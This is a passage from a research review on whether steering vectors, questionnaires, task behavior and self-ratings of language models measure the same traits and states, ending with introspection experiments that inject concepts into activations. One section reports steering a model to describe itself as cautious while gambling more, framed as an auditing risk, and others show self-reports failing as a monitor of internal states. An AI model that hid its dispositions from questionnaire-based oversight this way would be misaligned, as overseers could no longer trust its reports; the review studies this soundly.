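If both vectors raised both scores by 0.3, each would look successful compared with an unsteered model, but their specificity would be 0. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.083) would be too small to be useful.

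As a positive control, they told the models which framework to use. This separated the frameworks by 0.74 to 0.98, so the scoring could detect the difference. The vectors hardly separated them. Over 32 new dilemmas, specificity was 0.021, 0.012 and 0.001 in the three models, with upper confidence limits of 0.035 or less. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word in 5%, 8% and 33% of cases.

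This is because the vectors were nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.90. Any such pair can be written as v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that differs. If the vectors have equal length and cosine c, d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length, which is only 5% when c is 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of a generic instruction to apply some ethical framework.

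The doses in this experiment were at most half the natural dose, which might have been too weak. At one and two times the natural dose, the vectors passed the threshold in only one model. Both vectors lowered that model's utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more. Xu and Sun also tried activation patching, in which they copied the final prompt token's activations from a run with the instruction, but this barely separated the frameworks either.

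Some vectors pass the test. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, and their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28 at twice the natural dose. For the ethical frameworks, steering along the specific part alone also helped, recovering 25% to 40% of the instruction's effect at high doses before the answers deteriorated too much.

Researchers can use this test only when they have a rival in mind. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) looked for mixtures without one. They built a vector from the difference between medical and general answers, and had a language model describe what the vector added to the answers to 128 unrelated instructions. The descriptions ranged from immune signaling to fuel consumption in heavy traffic. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the underlying differences and found narrower directions,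 such as one for medical treatment and one for talk of research findings. Descriptions of these directions' effects were more alike, with average similarities of 0.33 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vector. Part of the improvement came from filtering out directions that were hard to interpret.

### Blind scoring

The judge in that study was told which answers came from the steered model, since its job was to describe what steering had added. That is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but in a test of an "anxiety" vector, a judge that has been told which answers should sound anxious may read anxiety into them. In blind scoring, the judge gets the answers in random order without being told the vector, dose or hypothesis.

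Xu and Sun's experiment comes close to this, because its scores depended only on the dilemma and the answer. But Kantian scores from a second language-model judge correlated only weakly with those from the first (0.22 to 0.34), although both judges led to the same conclusions about specificity. Pairs of identical answers are useful here because any consistent judge must give both answers the same score.

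### What a steering claim needs

Suppose a researcher wants to show that anxiety makes a model abandon coding tasks. The controls depend on which claim the researcher makes.

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| Steering along the direction makes the model abandon more tasks | A direction and layer chosen on other tasks; several doses with both signs; random directions matched for side effects; the share of tasks that change the wrong way; a competence check; blind scoring |
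| The unsteered model abandons tasks because of this direction | Natural doses; removal, and replacement with the calm average, at several layers; evidence that the removal took effect; removal of random directions |
| The direction carries anxiety | An independent manipulation check; tests on new kinds of text; rival vectors for anger, sadness and task difficulty, built in the same way; a positive control |

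The same requirements apply to steering with emotion vectors or a risk-taking direction. For the second and third claims, the researcher should also decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake a small, imprecise experiment's failure to detect a difference between anxiety and task difficulty for evidence that there is none.

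## Do questionnaires, task behavior and activations measure the same trait?

Testing an anxiety vector against rivals for anger and sadness shows whether one method can tell several constructs apart. Researchers also need to know whether different methods pick up the same construct. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both at once, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every score with every other score. Campbell and Fiske looked for four things:

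- Different measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero.
- They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should relate to each other in a similar way under every method.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher scores fifty models for risk-taking and agreeableness, using a questionnaire, a task and an activation score for each trait. The risk-taking task counts how many cards a model turns over in a gambling game. The agreeableness task counts how often it gives in to a user who disagrees. This gives six scores per model and 15 correlations between pairs of scores.

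Suppose also that every score is a sum of three independent parts:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

If each part except the error has a variance of 1, each score has a total variance of 1, and the two traits correlate at 0.2, the formula determines all 15 correlations. The table shows them for two sets of values.

| Pair of scores | Number of pairs | Formula | Mostly trait (a² = 0.6, b² = 0.1) | Mostly method (a² = 0.1, b² = 0.6) |
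|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 6 | a² | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Different traits, same method | 3 | 0.2a² + b² | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Different traits, different methods | 6 | 0.2a² | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The correlations in the "mostly trait" column support the constructs. In the "mostly method" column, the risk-taking questionnaire correlates at 0.62 with the agreeableness questionnaire and at only 0.10 with the card game. A tendency to agree with any statement could produce this pattern.

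A researcher who used only questionnaires might not notice the difference, because two questionnaires for risk-taking share both the trait and the method. They would correlate at a² + b², which is 0.70 in both columns.

The activation score isn't a separate method either if the researcher built its direction from sentences like those in the questionnaire.

### Correlations over models, personas and prompts

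A correlation also depends on what varies between the data points. For example, model A might rate its own risk-taking as 2 and turn over 12 cards when playing a timid character, then rate it as 4 and turn over 16 when playing a bold one. Model B, playing the same two characters, might rate itself 3 and 5 and turn over 4 and 8 cards. Within each model, higher self-ratings go with more cards. But model B has the higher average self-rating and turns over far fewer cards, so someone who used the questionnaire to pick the more cautious model would wrongly pick model A.

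Someone choosing between models needs correlations across models. Correlations across prompts within one model show whether its behavior changes when its self-report does. Correlations across personas show whether a model plays a character consistently, which it might do just because it reads the same character description before both tests.

### From agreement between questionnaires to disagreement with tasks

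Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, applied these standards to language models. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, that measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each model answered under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, so the correlations were calculated across prompts and personas within each model. To show discriminant validity, a model's matching scales had to correlate more strongly than its non-matching scales by at least 0.40 on average.

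Some models met the requirements under some prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. But both measures were questionnaires, and so were the 11 other tests that should relate to personality. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that prompting a model to have certain traits changed the social media posts it wrote. Those posts are closer to behavior than questionnaire answers are, but models are good at writing in character.

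*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 instruction-tuned models' questionnaire answers with their behavior on tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, implicit social bias, sycophancy, and two kinds of honesty about the model's own confidence. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%.

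The researchers also told models to be agreeable or self-controlled. The models' questionnaire answers clearly reflected these instructions, but their play in the card game didn't show whether they had been told to be self-controlled, and their sycophancy gave only weak and inconsistent signs that they had been told to be agreeable.

The weak correlations are less surprising for two reasons. First, they were computed over three ordinary prompts, three sampling temperatures and three repetitions, which may not change a model's disposition much. If risk-taking hardly varies, measures of it can't correlate strongly. Second, *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites research in which people's self-reports also correlated only weakly with behavioral measures of the same construct, at about 0 to 0.20. The persona result is harder to explain away, because the instructions did change the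 self-reports a lot.

### Twenty-five models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail on models because models don't vary along human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, including guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests) and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers).

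Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests. Three language-model judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
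| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match those judgments. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the estimate for any one factor is imprecise. Verbosity seems to be an exception to the mismatch, but this is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The mean across factors is better established, with an upper limit of 0.18.

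The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent, at least 0.93 for every factor. But when Contreras presented the same tendencies as multiple-choice scenarios instead of statements to rate, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (−0.07), even though both formats are self-reports.

The responsiveness row may show method variance. Self-reports agreed with model judges much more than with people, although people and judges agreed with each other. Language models may share a concept of a helpful assistant that affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the agreement. The evidence is thin. It rests on one uncorrected test (p = 0.04), and a single shared trait could still explain all three correlations. But a researcher who had validated this scale only against model judges would have been too confident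 in it.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

Asking a more specific question helps. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared Big Five items with items about one action, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". The specific items come from the theory of planned behavior, which holds that intentions are the immediate cause of actions. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

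The study covered 11 models and four tasks. Correlations were computed within each model, across about 54 conditions that varied the sampling temperature, random seed, system prompt and the policy the questionnaire asked about. In the table, "same conversation" means the model's questionnaire answers were still in its context while it did the task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
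|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 in the same conversation.

For sycophancy, the models' stated intentions were fairly similar whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation or separate ones (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire in the same conversation had changed the behavior it was supposed to predict. Across all tasks, nine of the 11 models no longer had a reliable positive correlation between self-reports and behavior when the conversations were separate. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the correlation for any of these nine.

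Honesty is the most promising case, because most of the correlation survived. The implicit-bias correlation also survived, but in the wrong direction: stronger stated intentions to be unbiased were correlated with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But it would still mislead anyone who took the model's stated intention at face value.

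These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations over 25 models. A model's intention about one card game can predict how that model plays it under different settings, even if general self-descriptions barely predict which models are more cautious.

### A matrix for simulated personas

The measures agree much more when models play personas. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, asked models to play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and 200 anonymous users whose personas came from chat logs. For each persona, the models filled in a questionnaire, chose between actions in 30 scenarios and answered 18 open-ended questions. The researchers scored the scenario choices with a fixed key and the open-ended answers with a language model. All three methods measured the same six facets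 of personality, such as assertiveness and intellectual curiosity.

For the well-known personas, questionnaire scores correlated on average at 0.80 with scenario scores for the same facet and at 0.71 with the open answers. Zhang and colleagues also applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Measures of the same facet agreed more than measures of different facets in 68% of tests for the well-known personas, and in 75% and 63% for the two sets of chat users. If each test compares two correlations, about half would pass by chance, so the facets are only partly distinct.

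Measures of a model's persona can agree with each other without matching outside ratings. Fans had rated the well-known personas on a website. When the prompt stated the persona's traits outright, the questionnaire scores correlated with the fans' ratings at 0.95. When the prompt gave only a character's dialogue or a description drawn from it, that correlation was about 0.30, although the questionnaire still agreed closely with the persona's scenario choices and open answers. The model's portrayal was therefore consistent across measures but often differed from the fans' impression of the character. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared style may inflate the agreement among the three measures, because all of them come from the same model given the same prompt.

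### Scoring a trait from activations

None of the studies above measured activations. Several from 2026 do, and they offer different kinds of evidence.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turn a persona vector, a direction for a character trait, into a score from 0 to 100. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and a language-model judge scores both sets of answers. They then measure how far along the line between the two sets of activations the model lies under a neutral prompt:

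score = low + c × (high − low)

If the judge scores the two extremes 20 and 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way from the low extreme to the high one (c = 0.4), the score is 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48.

Ma and colleagues' activation score changed less than any alternative when they reworded the prompts. For extraversion in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, its standard deviation over ten sets of questions was 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for judged open answers. But the average scores differed between methods, at 43 for activations, 48 and 67 for the questionnaires, and 59 for the open answers. Ma and colleagues didn't test which method best predicts behavior in a separate task. Stability isn't enough to show this, since Contreras's questionnaire was also very stable but failed to match behavior.

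*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B with 77 million human ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as similar in the human data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and in the model if their directions are similar. Across all pairs of 385 traits, the human and model similarities correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 without near-synonyms.

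This is good evidence that the results meet Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits relate to each other in the same way under different methods. Some of the agreement came from the prompts, which told the model to play characters whom people had rated as extreme on the trait. Geng and colleagues could also extract 220 traits without character names, and for those traits, leaving the names out lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64.

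The directions transferred less well to new text. When Geng and colleagues ran the model on quotations from 256 other characters, the resulting profiles correlated with human ratings at a median of 0.33 across all traits. Some failures are understandable, such as Little John's blunt lines scoring as cold although people see him as a warm companion. The study also tests how the model represents traits, rather than which traits it has. A model could represent recklessness accurately and still play a card game cautiously.

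Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested behavior in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They searched an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish high-trait from low-trait reactions to the same situation. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After extensive rewording, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature was less robust, and the difference between its two counts fell from 274 to 151.

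They then steered with these features while the model gave advice in new situations. The share of neurotic choices was 21% without steering, rising to 44% in one direction and falling to 10% in the other. Openness barely changed, going from 52% to 54% in one direction and staying at 52% in the other. Steering also changed scores on a test of social abilities, and they link these changes to research on people. For example, the conscientiousness feature improved teamwork and responsibility. Some matches of this kind are easy to find because there are many abilities and a large literature to draw on. The advice test compared the features with a persona prompt and a difference-of-means vector, so it doesn't show what an unrelated feature would have done.

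Liu and colleagues wrote 3,200 scenarios for 20 behavioral patterns, including financial and recreational risk-taking. A model's questionnaire score differed from how often it made the matching choice by 22.7 percentage points on average. This gap alone doesn't show that the two measure different traits, since a rating scale and a choice rate needn't use the same units. Behavior also depended on the setting, with profiles based on what a model would do itself correlating at only about 0.63 with its profiles in tasks.

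Researchers built two steering directions for each pattern, one from the reasons for a choice and one from the final answers. The average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.37. In one scenario, both directions made a model leave its groceries unpacked. With the direction from reasons, the model explained that it preferred to be spontaneous and flexible. With the direction from answers, it said that it wasn't in the mood and that it was no big deal. A test that recorded only the choice would have scored the two directions the same, even though the second produced apathy instead of flexibility. Directions built from reasons in first-person scenarios also worked in tasks, where reversing their sign changed the rate of matching choices by 67 points, compared with 80 points in first-person scenarios.

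### Nine directions for risk-taking

Questionnaires and tasks use different prompts, so a model might respond differently because the prompts put it in different internal states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) reduced this difference as far as they could by adding the same direction to the model's activations, at the same strength, during questionnaires and tasks. If one disposition drives both what a model says and what it does, adding a direction for that disposition should change its questionnaire answers and its task behavior.

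The study used four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured their behavior with two gambling tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many cards to turn over; good cards add to the score and bad cards reduce it. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon raises both the reward and the risk that it bursts. The study also used two questionnaires. DOSPERT has direct questions about risky activities. The 44-item Big Five questionnaire is scored by how closely the answers match the personality profile of people who take risks.

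The nine directions came from four kinds of material:

- **Task instructions (two directions).** One was built from commands such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and the other from statements of intention about the game.
- **The model's own choices (two).** These compare game situations in which the model would take many cards or pumps with situations in which it would take few.
- **Descriptions of risk-takers (three).** These mention things like speculative investments and thrill-seeking, but not the games.
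- **Big Five profiles (two).** These describe someone open, outgoing, careless, disagreeable and calm, and never mention risk.

For each direction, Kocielnik and colleagues steered with a positive and a negative dose and took the difference between the two results. They divided this difference by its standard deviation across random directions, and counted an effect only if the result exceeded 3.5 with the expected sign. Each cell in the table is one combination of a direction, a model and a task or questionnaire.

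| Source of the direction | Behavior: cells with an effect | Behavior: median effect | Self-report: cells with an effect | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on Big Five |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | few | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40 with the row below | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 31 of 40 with the row above | 8.9 |

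Directions built from trait descriptions made models describe themselves as risk-takers in most of the conditions tested, but never detectably increased their gambling. Directions built from the models' own choices increased gambling without detectably changing how the models described themselves. Raising the steering strength up to eightfold didn't make any additional kind of direction reliably change both measures.

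The own-choice directions probably don't represent a general disposition to take risks either. A direction built from one game had only 7% as much effect in the other. Models may turn over more cards when the odds are better, so the direction could partly represent how favorable the game looks. The activations came from the last token before the answer, so the direction may also act on the answer itself, as the vector in Yuan and Vlachos's reasoning experiment seemed to do.

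### What remained without the quantity cues

Only the task instructions seemed to affect both words and actions. But in both games, taking more risk means giving a larger number, so a direction built from "flip as many cards as possible" might make the model prefer large quantities rather than more risk.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for possible shortcuts, including large quantities, the wording of the task, the response format and agreement with questionnaire items. They removed the components along these directions from each steering vector and steered again. The task-instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behavior (95% interval 18% to 47%), and most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues. The remaining effect did not exceed the threshold for random directions at any dose. The own-choice directions kept 74%, and the directions that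 changed self-report kept about 65% of their effect on it.

This is strong evidence that the task-instruction directions changed behavior largely through quantities. It is weaker evidence that they contained no risk-taking. Players take risks in these games by choosing larger numbers, so the subtraction could have removed some of the risk-taking as well. A game in which the smaller number is the riskier choice would separate the two explanations.

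Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether the directions for behavior and self-report overlap. When they removed the part of a behavior-moving vector that it shared with the self-report directions, which were derived from trait descriptions, the vector kept at least 92% of its effect. The self-report directions overlapped much more with each other. The direction derived from descriptions of risk-takers kept 7% of its effect after they removed what it shared with all the other self-report directions combined.

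Vectors that are separate where they enter the model can still depend on the same later computation. Deleting a set of directions from the activations at every layer and token weakened steering more than subtracting them from the steering vector did. With this method, the own-choice directions kept 40% of their effect on behavior. Deleting the twelve shortcuts this way almost eliminated steering of self-report, but it also changed the answers of unsteered models. The shared computation may therefore produce numeric answers and be unrelated to risk.

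### Making a model say one thing and do another

Because the two kinds of direction barely overlap, researchers can combine them. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a behavior direction B with a self-report direction S:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length 1

The weight β ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was +1 or −1. With s = +1, self-report and behavior changed in the same direction 91% of the time. With s = −1, they changed in opposite directions 77% of the time, ranging from 69% to 89% across models. The same model could be pushed to describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or as less cautious while taking less.

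These percentages count the direction of each change but not its size. Putting more weight on self-report also weakened the effect on behavior. The result is largely expected from the earlier ones, since adding two nearly independent vectors should produce roughly both effects. It matters for auditing because someone with access to a model's activations could make it riskier while its questionnaire answers looked cautious.

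The experiment shows that nine reasonable ways of finding "the risk-taking direction" gave vectors for different things, and that a vector's agreement with a questionnaire didn't predict whether it affected gambling. Because the experiment covers only one trait, it can't supply the correlations between different traits that Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires. It also can't rule out a tenth direction that affects both measures.

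This seems to conflict with the steering results of Liu and colleagues, whose directions changed choices in many settings. But in their scenarios, a model chooses between described courses of action that each fit one side of the trait, while the card game offers only numbers. A direction that makes a model talk like a risk-taker could also make it pick the description that sounds risky. Their directions also came from reasons for choices, which may be a better source than descriptions of people. Steering the card game with one of their directions for financial risk would help show whether the source or the type of task explains the difference.

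## Do a model's self-ratings track the internal states they name?

The questionnaires discussed so far mostly ask about lasting traits. A model could describe its traits inaccurately and still report a passing state accurately, just as people who misjudge their own generosity can usually tell when they are tired. If models can do this, someone without access to a model's activations could monitor its states by asking it to rate them numerically.

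Suppose a model rates its happiness at 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. The 7 is an accurate measurement only if:

- the rating depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different number;
- it follows happiness more closely than it follows interest or general good cheer;
- it follows the model's own state rather than the user's mood;
- the question doesn't change the state it asks about.

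According to Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, a model has privileged access to itself if it explains itself more accurately than another model could with the same resources and the same view of the first model's inputs and outputs. Otherwise, a self-rating of 7 may be what any reader would guess from the transcript.

### Asking at every turn

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested self-ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday, such as moving to a new city, and the other 40 were meant to raise or lower one of the four states.

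After each reply, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now", and told the model to answer only with a number. The original conversation continued without the question. They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a model that gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40% has a rating of 5.4.

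To build a probe for wellbeing, they told each model to be happy or sad while it answered the same neutral questions, then compared the two sets of activations. They built the other probes in the same way, for 32 combinations of model and state, and checked them in three ways:

- They steered replies up and down along each probe's direction. A separate model that compared the two replies picked the intended one 63% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
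- They told the models, in the middle of a conversation, to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, and did the same for the other states. The probe scores differed in the right direction in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31.
- They compared the score at the token where a reply begins with the average score over the reply. The two correlated positively in 30 combinations.

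These checks show that the probes usually detect how happy or bored a reply sounds, but not that the model has a mood separate from its tone.

### The question changes the reading

The table shows averages over the eight models. The two right-hand columns give the change in the rating, in standard deviations (SD), for each SD of the probe score, after removing the overall trend across turns.

| State | Rating, turn 1 to 10 | Probe score, turn 1 to 10 | Association with the probe before the question | Association with the probe after the question |
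|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Over a conversation, the models rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe scores for all three fell. The ratings were almost unrelated to the probe scores for the reply just before the question, which explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings across all 32 combinations. The scores at the start of the answer explained more, but still only 8.4%.

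Martorell and Bianchi then compared the probe score at the start of the model's answer to a question about feelings with the score at the start of its next ordinary reply. The question moved the score by a median of 3.1 SD. A question about the length of the last response moved it about as far and in the same direction, so the shift doesn't come from asking about feelings.

The shift removed most of the ranking, which a constant shift would have preserved. Scores at the start of one ordinary reply correlated with scores at the start of the next at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. Scores after the question correlated with scores at the start of ordinary replies at only 0.00 to 0.17.

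Psychologists call this effect reactivity, and it also occurs in people. Asking someone to report an emotion can change their bodily response to it. In the models, the shift may come from the answer format. Every question required a bare number, and activations just before a digit probably differ from those just before advice about moving house. Testing a neutral question that requires a sentence would show how much of the shift comes from the format. Whatever the cause, a probe reading taken during the answer doesn't reliably indicate the state during the conversation.

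### Does the rating depend on the state?

Steering along the probe's direction, applied throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Going from the negative to the positive dose raised the wellbeing rating by 2.1 points on average and the other ratings by about one point.

The effect of a probe's direction on self-ratings is weaker evidence of access than it seems, because random directions can also change the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi tried random directions in two small Llama models, and the probe's direction changed the rating more than any of the 20 random directions in only four of eight cases. In the smallest model, some random directions changed a rating by almost 4 points.

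The study also steered different parts of the text separately in the Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Steering only the reply before the question moved that reply's probe score by 9 to 16 SD, but changed the rating by at most 0.05 points. Steering only from the question onward produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. The model could attend to its activations from the reply, but its rating hardly depended on them. This is the study's most direct test of access, although it covers only one small model.

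### Whose state, and which one?

A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the state it named in only 9 of the 32 combinations, close to the 8 expected by chance with four probes. For example, the same Llama model's focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

Ratings of different states also correlated with each other at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores hardly correlated after the question. This looks like method variance, such as a general tendency to give high numbers. Similarity between the probes' directions explained only 3% of the variation in how strongly ratings were associated with probes for other states.

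The ratings were barely specific to the model, either. Self-ratings had associations of 0.31 to 0.44 with the models' ratings of "the assistant" and 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user. For focus, self-ratings were closer to the ratings of the user than to those of "the assistant". Some overlap would be reasonable, because a cheerful conversation could affect both parties, but a good measure should separate them better.

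### What a defender of self-report can reply

A defender of the self-ratings could object that the probes may measure the mood a reply expresses, which could differ from the model's internal state. Martorell and Bianchi accept this possibility, but answer that a rating that doesn't track the mood of the last reply is a poor measure of that mood. Someone who believes the model has a state that its tone doesn't reveal can reject this answer, but then needs another way to check the ratings.

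Noise in the probes could also weaken the measured associations, but not enough to explain values of 0.02 to 0.11. The probe score at a reply's first token had a median correlation of only 0.32 to 0.45 with the average score over the same reply, depending on the state. If we treat these figures as the probes' reliability, a perfect rating could still correlate with the probe at about 0.57 to 0.67.

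A better defense is that the models answered the question they were asked, since "right now" refers to the moment of answering. The wellbeing and interest ratings do follow the probe score at that moment somewhat, but that score comes from the same computation as the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Asking how the model felt while writing its last response removes the ambiguity, but this raised the association with the earlier probe score by at most 0.05.

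The study also tested only one wording per state and didn't let models reason before answering. It used compressed versions of fairly small models, so today's largest models might do better. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings were no more closely tied to their internal state before the question.

Ratings of confidence may track a model's internal states better than ratings of mood do. Martorell and Bianchi cite research by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models form a representation of confidence while answering and keep it until someone asks about it. If that is right, self-ratings can be accurate when the model has already computed the quantity as part of its task.

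### Injecting a known concept

Nobody knows a model's true mood during an ordinary conversation, so its self-rating can only be compared with another imperfect measure. Lindsey avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025) by putting a known concept into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models.

Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The vector was added from just before this question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer coherently reported a thought before mentioning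 the word, then named the thought correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

The yes-or-no question matters because a vector for "bread" makes a model likely to output "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. That effect doesn't explain why the model would first answer that it detects a thought. Lindsey takes this first answer as indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't demonstrate such a representation.

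In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on activations from before the question, whereas the small Llama model's mood ratings hardly depended on such activations.

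### What the follow-ups found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials and Llama in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model reported one in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

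If the models had access to the injected concept, even their wrong guesses should resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but cannot identify it, and that correct guesses come from the vector's ordinary effect on word choice.

Some of the detection may also come from a tendency to agree with strange claims. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a setting where it rarely said "yes" about another model, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. The detection rate at those layers was always higher than this, so the tendency doesn't explain all of the detection.

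*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects a concept injected into its activations. Some features push the model to answer "no" by default when asked whether it detects an injection. An injection activates many earlier features, which suppress these "no" features and allow the model to answer "yes". Resetting the "no" features to their normal activity during an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

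The training that turns a raw model into an assistant strongly affects these reports. Before that training, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the finished assistant, removing the direction linked to refusals raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. So a "no" from the assistant may reflect a learned habit of denying that it has thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested the effect of prompts, injecting concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, according to a summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

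The main criticism is that the models may detect only that a trial is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every injected trial in Lindsey's design is also unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When they added "manipulated by the prompt" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

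These results suggest the open-weight models respond to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They also concede that a system could monitor its own state without knowing where it came from. But a simple program that few people would call introspective would pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever activations get too large.

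### Why one ability doesn't imply the other

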